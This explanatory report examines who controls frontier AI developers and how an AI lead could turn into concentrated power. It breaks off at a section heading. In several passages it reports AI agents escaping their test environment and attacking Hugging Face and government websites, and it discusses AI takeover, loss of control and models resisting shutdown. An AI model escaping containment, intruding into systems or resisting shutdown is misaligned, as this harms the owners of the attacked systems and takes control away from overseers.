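# Power Concentration from Superintelligence: Who Would Control It, and Can Democratic Deliberation Govern It?

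## What does it mean to control a superintelligence, and what is democratic deliberation?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly surpasses the best human experts in nearly all cognitive work, including scientific research, planning and persuasion. Several companies are trying to build it. Whoever directed such a system could use machines to do what now takes the cooperation of thousands or millions of people. The need for that cooperation is one of the main limits on heads of government and companies today. This is why people worry about power concentration, in which very few people make the important decisions and nobody else can check or remove them. One proposed safeguard is deliberation, in which the people who must live with a decision, or their representatives, learn about the issue and then have a reasoned discussion.

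Definitions of superintelligence vary little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) adds that cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including that of inventors, and that economic growth could speed up by several orders of magnitude. The paper assumes these effects to explore their consequences and does not argue that they will happen. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It need not be superintelligent. Ten million copies of an AI as capable as a competent engineer, working day and night for the price of electricity, would probably qualify.

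Progress from there could be quick if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think its early stages are arguably already visible in how much AI engineering coding agents do. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since shifted to earlier dates.

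### Why alignment leaves the question of control open

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that somebody intends for it. Researchers have not solved this problem, and much of the writing on AI risk is about what happens if they fail. But a system that faithfully followed its instructions and never deceived the person giving them would be equally well aligned planning vaccination campaigns for a health ministry or arrests for a secret police force. The definition leaves open whose goals the system pursues, and no advance in engineering can settle that. A developer can train a system to follow written principles or the law instead of one person's orders, but someone still has to choose the principles.

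Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, uses the term "post-alignment risks" for the catastrophes that remain possible after this technical success, such as permanent dictatorship. He thinks people would keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if its controllers let them. This strong claim assumes that the controllers would be few, or at least far stronger than everyone else, which is much of what is in dispute. The weaker claim, that a system working exactly as designed can still shift power among people, is hard to deny.

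### Four kinds of control

Controlling an AI system can mean owning the company that makes it, commanding it, setting the values it acquires in training, or being able to stop it. The same person often has more than one of these kinds of control, but different people can hold each one.

Suppose a company called Halden has built a superintelligence. Pension funds hold most of Halden's shares. Halden has leased the system to a defence ministry, whose officials give it its daily orders. About twenty researchers wrote the principles that shaped its training and decided which answers to reward. The computers are in a neighbouring country. The ministry orders the system to identify the organisers of a lawful protest for arrest, and the system refuses, as the researchers trained it to. The ministry can give the system orders but cannot make it obey this one. The pension funds can vote in new directors,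 who can order the system's retraining, but that takes time. The neighbouring government can shut the system down within the hour by cutting off the electricity, but it cannot make the system do anything.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who has it and at what level. By that definition, the ministry controls thousands of everyday tasks but not this one. The researchers' control is the least visible and reaches furthest, because it shapes every conversation with every copy of the system. The power to stop the system is only a veto, and it weakens once hospitals and banks depend on the system or someone runs a copy elsewhere.

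Spreading one kind of control does not spread the others. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders from many countries develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks) within a framework set by a government. That would broaden ownership, but someone with only a few shares would have no power to direct the AI. Similarly, Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, argues in *Reframing Impact Democratization* that a country with its own servers and chips has received only the terminals of a central authority if the model still carries the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing.

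In Halden's case, four parties hold the four kinds of control and obstruct one another, which is a partial safeguard. If one person held all four, the only remaining check would be the system's refusal to obey. All four kinds also depend on alignment having worked, because a misaligned superintelligence might resist orders, retraining and shutdown.

### Power concentration and what it is not

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power and describe it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define AI-driven power concentration as *extreme* when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group severely disempowers a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

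An actor might acquire the power through better AI models, through chips and data centres that others lack, or by adding AI to something it already has, such as a security service. A lead in models could grow over years, open suddenly in an intelligence explosion, or change hands at once if someone hacked the systems or seized them by force. The resulting disempowerment could be political, economic or military. It could also be epistemic, meaning that the actor controls what people can know.

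AI differs most from older tools of power in how it could entrench those who control it. Heads of state have always relied on generals and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, who might turn against them. Loyal AI systems could fill those posts. Populations have been able to withhold their labour and military service, but automation could remove the need for both. Leaders die and a society's values change, but values built into AI systems might persist. Stead and Hobbs add that a society may become too dependent on the systems to give them up, and that a self-sustaining lead in AI could hold off rival states and companies.

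Under this definition, nobody could confirm a case of extreme concentration until well after it had happened, because calling an arrangement irreversible is a forecast. Stead and Hobbs also require the actor to *use* its power to disempower others. A ruler whom nobody could remove, but who had so far left everyone alone, might not meet their definition, though he plainly fits the broader idea of unchecked decision-making by a few. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit would say that his subjects are already unfree, because they live at his mercy. The narrower definition still has some merit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

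Ordinary inequality falls well short of this, because the powerful still have rivals and still need other people. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that over 800 million people live on less than three dollars a day while the three richest men are together worth more than a trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of it.

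In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control in pursuit of their own goals, and the people who built them lose power along with everyone else. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of power. The International AI Safety Report draws a related distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes up this distinction. Hadshar's test for power concentration is whether some humans still hold power at the end, though she concedes that many scenarios would mix human and machine control. For example, a president who signs whatever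 an AI adviser drafts would be hard to classify.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that, in the extreme case, almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. One of the two concepts writers generally use for this, both from Nick Bostrom, is a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition if it chooses. EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives this advantage depends on the circumstances, since one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also notes that dominating opponents may be much harder than destroying them. A state that can annihilate its enemies but would perish in the retaliation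 has no decisive advantage over them.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. A singleton therefore need not involve power concentration if its inhabitants decide what it does and can replace the people who run it.

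An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may decline to use it and so never form a singleton, and states could form a singleton by treaty with no one in the lead. Bostrom favors a singleton because it could solve coordination problems that defeat a world of independent powers, above all arms races. His main objection is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because no independent society would exist outside it. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

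### What deliberation adds to a vote

Deliberative democracy is the theory that political decisions get their legitimacy from public reasoning among equals as well as from voting. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out the theory's best-known test in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He argued that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone with something relevant to say can take part, everyone has an equal chance to speak, participants mean what they say, and only the better argument sways them.

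Habermas used those conditions as a standard for judging real procedures. No actual meeting satisfies them, and he did not expect one to. In his account, citizens argue informally in the press, in associations and among themselves, and the opinions they form put pressure on parliaments and courts. Only parliaments and courts make binding decisions. He considered a majority vote legitimate as a provisional end to an argument that the losers may reopen.

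The American political scientist James Fishkin started from a more practical complaint about opinion polls. One vote among millions hardly ever changes a result, so most people have little reason to study an issue, and polls record answers they have barely thought about. Some respondents invent an opinion. When researchers in Cincinnati around 1980 asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave a view. Fishkin's remedy is the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a representative random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small moderated groups, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and then repeat the survey. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to consider the matter. Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen by lot, but they go on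 to agree on recommendations, or occasionally a decision, together.

Fishkin acknowledges that political equality, real deliberation and mass participation are very hard to achieve together, and that a random sample gives up mass participation. The philosopher Cristina Lafont goes further. Once the participants have learned and changed their minds, they no longer think as the public does, so she asks why the millions who were not in the room should defer to them. This question matters little if the assembly only advises, but it becomes serious when anyone proposes to give the assembly binding authority, the power to make a decision that those affected must follow and cannot set aside.

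Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, considers deliberation a good model for specific government decisions, but objects to the hope that it will dissolve all disagreement about values. He imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, that votes on everything anyone builds there. The Muslim residents would probably never get to build a mosque. The example is a strong objection to unlimited majority rule but a weaker one to Habermas, who held that individual rights and popular self-government presuppose each other, and whose test the Muslim residents could use to reject a ban on the mosque.

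### Three meanings of "democratic control"

People who call for democratic control of AI may want different things. Dickens distinguishes three goals: giving many people access to powerful AI, having a democratic government control it, and letting the public vote on what it should do.

When companies talk about democratising AI, they usually mean giving more people access to it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four senses of the term in use (wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits, and democratic governance) and warned that they can conflict. For example, the public might well vote to restrict access to an AI tool for discovering drugs, because it can also find new toxins and relatively few people need it. Universal access gives everyone some command over an AI system, but the developer may keep the other three kinds of control.

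If an elected government controls a superintelligence, voters can dismiss the officials who command it and who probably also have the power to stop it. Between elections, though, those officials would hold an unusually powerful tool, so the arrangement is only as democratic as the checks on them. *When is AI democratic?* (Nasi, 2026) judges AI by its outcome, calling it democratic when it redistributes power and makes power relations more symmetrical. A government that used superintelligence to escape its own courts would fail that test even if it had won office fairly.

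The last option is for the public itself to set the rules, including the values that go into training. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that democratising AI effectively requires this kind of democratic governance and alignment, above all for decisions that affect a whole society. Masley thinks it would go badly. He notes that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and that a model that mirrored the median American would be unsure about evolution. But his evidence comes from ordinary polls, which Fishkin distrusts, and it doesn't show what the same people would say after a weekend of briefings and argument. It also bears more on what a model should assert as fact than on what a government or company may order it to do. A public could leave historical and scientific questions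 to the evidence and still decide who may command the system, for what purposes, and who can shut it down.

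## Who controls the most capable AI now, and who can overrule them?

Five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and a few Chinese ones are the main frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. A chief executive runs each American company day to day. At four of the five, a founder or a small group of founders holds about half the shareholder votes or more. At the fifth, OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors. US and EU authorities can investigate these companies, fine them or stop buying from them, but have little say over what the companies build. The Chinese government has much more say over its own developers.

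### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The new shareholders got almost no power over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. The two that matter most for control consist of a single share each.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one of these shares, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company jointly owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders split the rest of those votes, and Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect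 the outcome". Amazon and Google are among the partners whose shares carry no votes.

According to the figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Their special share would let them outvote everyone else even if they gave away nearly all of that stock. But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share also lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to take over when enough of them have left.

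The board, which Anthropic says selects and oversees the company's leadership, can dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. This would take four of seven votes, so in principle the trust's directors could remove him even if every director chosen by the founders objected. The trustees could not remove him themselves. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, so they would have to persuade or replace their directors.

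The trust's majority is also less secure than it appears. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that for one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trustees' nominee, or their dismissal of the sitting director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. The trust therefore fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In October one of the trust's seats was vacant, so its appointees had three of the six votes. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous writer loops. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably count as a conflict, but a tie would still leave him in office.

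Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees choose their own successors, though the founders helped pick the original group. The four serving in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

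Most of Anthropic's decisions to release a model never reach its board or its trust. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the company's own safety policy has the chief executive and one other officer judge whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. A release needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's system adds little to the risks that other developers already pose. Sharma wonders whether anyone would insist on a delay that meant missing a revenue target.

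An outside investor who believed Anthropic was breaking the trust agreement could sue to enforce it only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the valuation of more than $2 trillion that Anthropic sought, that would probably require more than $100 billion of stock. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A law professor in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives the contrasting example of Twitter, whose directors were in effect bound to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse such an offer. But other experts note that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide what counts as benefiting humanity, so the law allows its directors to put the mission first but does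 not require them to.

### OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees threatened to quit, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff and its investors' money. Employees used their power to walk out to protect the chief executive, but they could also use it to stop him from harming the public.

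OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now owns about 26% of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The directors can dismiss Altman, and if they won't, the foundation can replace them. OpenAI considers this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the reorganisation, considers it a major loss for the public.

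The main weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members, including Altman, so most of the people who could overrule a bad decision by the company's board would be the ones who made it. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

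Kolter's committee has the unusual power to halt the release of a model even when it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than a contract clause, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or why the committee intervened. If the committee does not intervene, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision.

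The committee can act only on what it knows, and its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that they were its own. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

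California's attorney general can enforce the agreement in court. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to reopen the agreement because it made a stock market listing difficult.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three American companies have more conventional structures, and two of them have fewer checks on the person in charge. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, whose board can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer manage the company, but they own shares with ten votes each and together hold about half of all votes. If they agreed, they could in practice choose the board and so decide whether Pichai keeps his job.

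Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. When SpaceX listed its shares in June, it gave him stock with extra votes. Neither company has anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

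These arrangements are common among technology companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says they are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal rights slightly trailed. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss is as free to release a dangerous product as to delay it at their expense.

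Suppliers also have a veto. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Amazon and Google may have no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic rents much of its computing power from them.

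### What the American government can do

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the accord's title does not mean that anyone had built a superintelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards.

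Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes its terms as voluntary standards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The reports go to an "independent committee", which Zuckerberg says means each company's own board, so at Meta the auditor would report to directors he can replace. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start". By November he was proposing that Congress let the government block risky training, which indicates that regulators can do little to stop it now.

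The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can at least compel answers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety, but it has no general authority to decide whether the company should have built the model.

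The government has used its power as a customer more aggressively. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies prioritize government orders. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused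 to suspend a supply-chain-risk designation made under a separate law while that case continued.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the concentration of power. People who fear the state could agree because officials tried to cripple a company for refusing to help with surveillance, and people who fear the companies could agree because a private firm decided what an elected government's armed forces could do with its product. The government could punish Anthropic but did not get the terms it wanted, and Anthropic could refuse only because a court was willing to hear its case and it had other customers. Relations had improved by September, when Amodei dined alone with Trump.

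American states have some power too. Under a California law, SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and can face penalties for not following it, which also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a new framework to satisfy that law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's existing voluntary policy. For example, the new framework largely excludes models that OpenAI uses internally, which the voluntary policy covers.

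### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more direct powers. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it does not cover military uses. The Commission also cannot dismiss the chief executive of an American company or stop a company from training a model in the United States.

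China's government has power over its AI developers at nearly every stage. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and state funds own small "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba that can carry a board seat. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Ma later gave up control of the company. In 2026 regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

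The Chinese state can overrule any AI developer in the country, and no independent court or press is likely to stop it. But companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still make their own research decisions and compete with one another. Many also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. Neither the company nor the government can recall a copy that someone is running in another country.

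### What outsiders cannot see

All these checks rely on information that the developers mostly control. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little. Stock market listings help somewhat. In early October, loops complained that Anthropic's trust agreement was still secret, and by the end of the month Anthropic had filed it with its prospectus. OpenAI has put off its own listing and has not published the contract that determines which decisions count as "safety and security" and so need its safety committee's approval.

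News of accidents has also come late. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that the company's agents had also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed these intrusions, so an outside auditor who relied on its records would have missed them too.

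The largest capability gap may be between the models AI companies sell and those they have not released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report relies largely on insiders' accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is.

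Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from people who would misuse it. It also leaves the most capable AI in the world in the hands of a few companies' staff. Customers and independent researchers cannot use it, and most of the rules that apply on release do not cover it. Some developers have consulted members of the public about how AI should behave, but the people consulted do not have the power to direct, inspect or stop these systems, or to replace the people in charge.

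| Who | Direct a developer | Inspect it | Stop a release | Replace its leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Yes, as executives | Yes | Yes | Elect three of seven directors |
| Anthropic's trust | No | Mainly through its directors | Through its directors; must also approve some risk reports | Elects four of seven directors, but employees may get the last word on one |
| OpenAI's foundation | Only through the directors it appoints | Yes, through its safety committee | Yes, through its safety committee | Yes, by replacing the company's directors |
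| Page and Brin at Google | Only through the board | Only through the board | Only through the board | In practice yes, if they agree |
| Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and outside shareholders cannot realistically remove them |
| US federal government | As a customer; emergency powers remain largely untested | Yes, by subpoena in an investigation | No general power | No |
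| California | No | Partly, through required notices, meetings and reports | No general power, but can sue over broken commitments | No |
| European Commission | No | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Chinese government, over Chinese developers | Yes, when it chooses | Yes | Yes, but cannot recall published weights | In practice, yes |

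## Could a small lead in AI become a lasting lead in power?

The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, still thinks one company could come to threaten the US military. In her scenario, an intelligence explosion turns a lead of a few months into a huge difference in capability, which the leader then uses to gain economic and military strength. The evidence for the early steps in this scenario is much better than for the later ones.

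### When AI does the research

Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper estimates that AI labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, because developers keep adding chips and making models more efficient and smarter. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI does about as much research as people do, the total grows at close to the AI rate. When that research is about AI itself, it produces better models, which do better research. The paper predicts that this will lead to a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

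Two things slow the loop down. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much they matter. AI progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If chips keep arriving at the usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

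speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then adjusts for ideas having become harder to find, and arrives at roughly ten. She compares this to putting every researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

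By the same formula, a developer with a hundred times the research labour but no extra chips would improve its software only ten times as fast. A rival with equally good AI and four times as many chips as that developer would improve its software at least twice as fast as the developer would.

### What is a three-month lag worth?

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a three-month lag, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 if capability doubles once a year and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month, even though the follower is three months behind in both cases.

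Capability has no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much an eightfold advantage would matter. One common measure is effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which is 17 to 20 doublings. An eightfold advantage is only three doublings, so on this measure, monthly doubling would put the leader noticeably ahead, but by much less than GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2.

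A small lead in AI could become a lasting lead in power if progress became much faster. GPT-2 was barely coherent in 2019, and four years later GPT-4 could answer questions fluently on almost any subject. If progress became 16 times as fast, a developer three months behind would have the equivalent of GPT-2 when the leader had GPT-4. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of a gap so large that neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could defend against the leader's AI. If that AI were Claude, for example, people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the police and army also depended on the leader's AI, a company whose AI was loyal to its chief executive could take over the state.

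This calculation assumes the lag stays the same. A leader might lengthen it by attracting more investment and buying more chips, or by keeping its best model to itself. Followers might shorten it by hiring the leader's staff or copying its methods. Even with a constant lag, the gap in capability shrinks if progress slows. Once capability is back to doubling yearly, the factor of 8 falls to 1.2. To stay ahead, a leader would have to use the fast period to gain something more durable, such as factories, weapons or control of the chip supply.

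### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

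The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

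Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, and it cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic's lead depends partly on knowledge that rivals could use if it leaked.

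Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders, who saw only the public models, might easily have missed the acceleration. But faster progress does not prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, improve two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration. New training methods explain much of that speedup.

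Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She estimates that researchers work about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

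Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects capabilities advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed.

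This evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, because METR did not examine them and their research may be accelerating just as much.

### How quickly do followers catch up?

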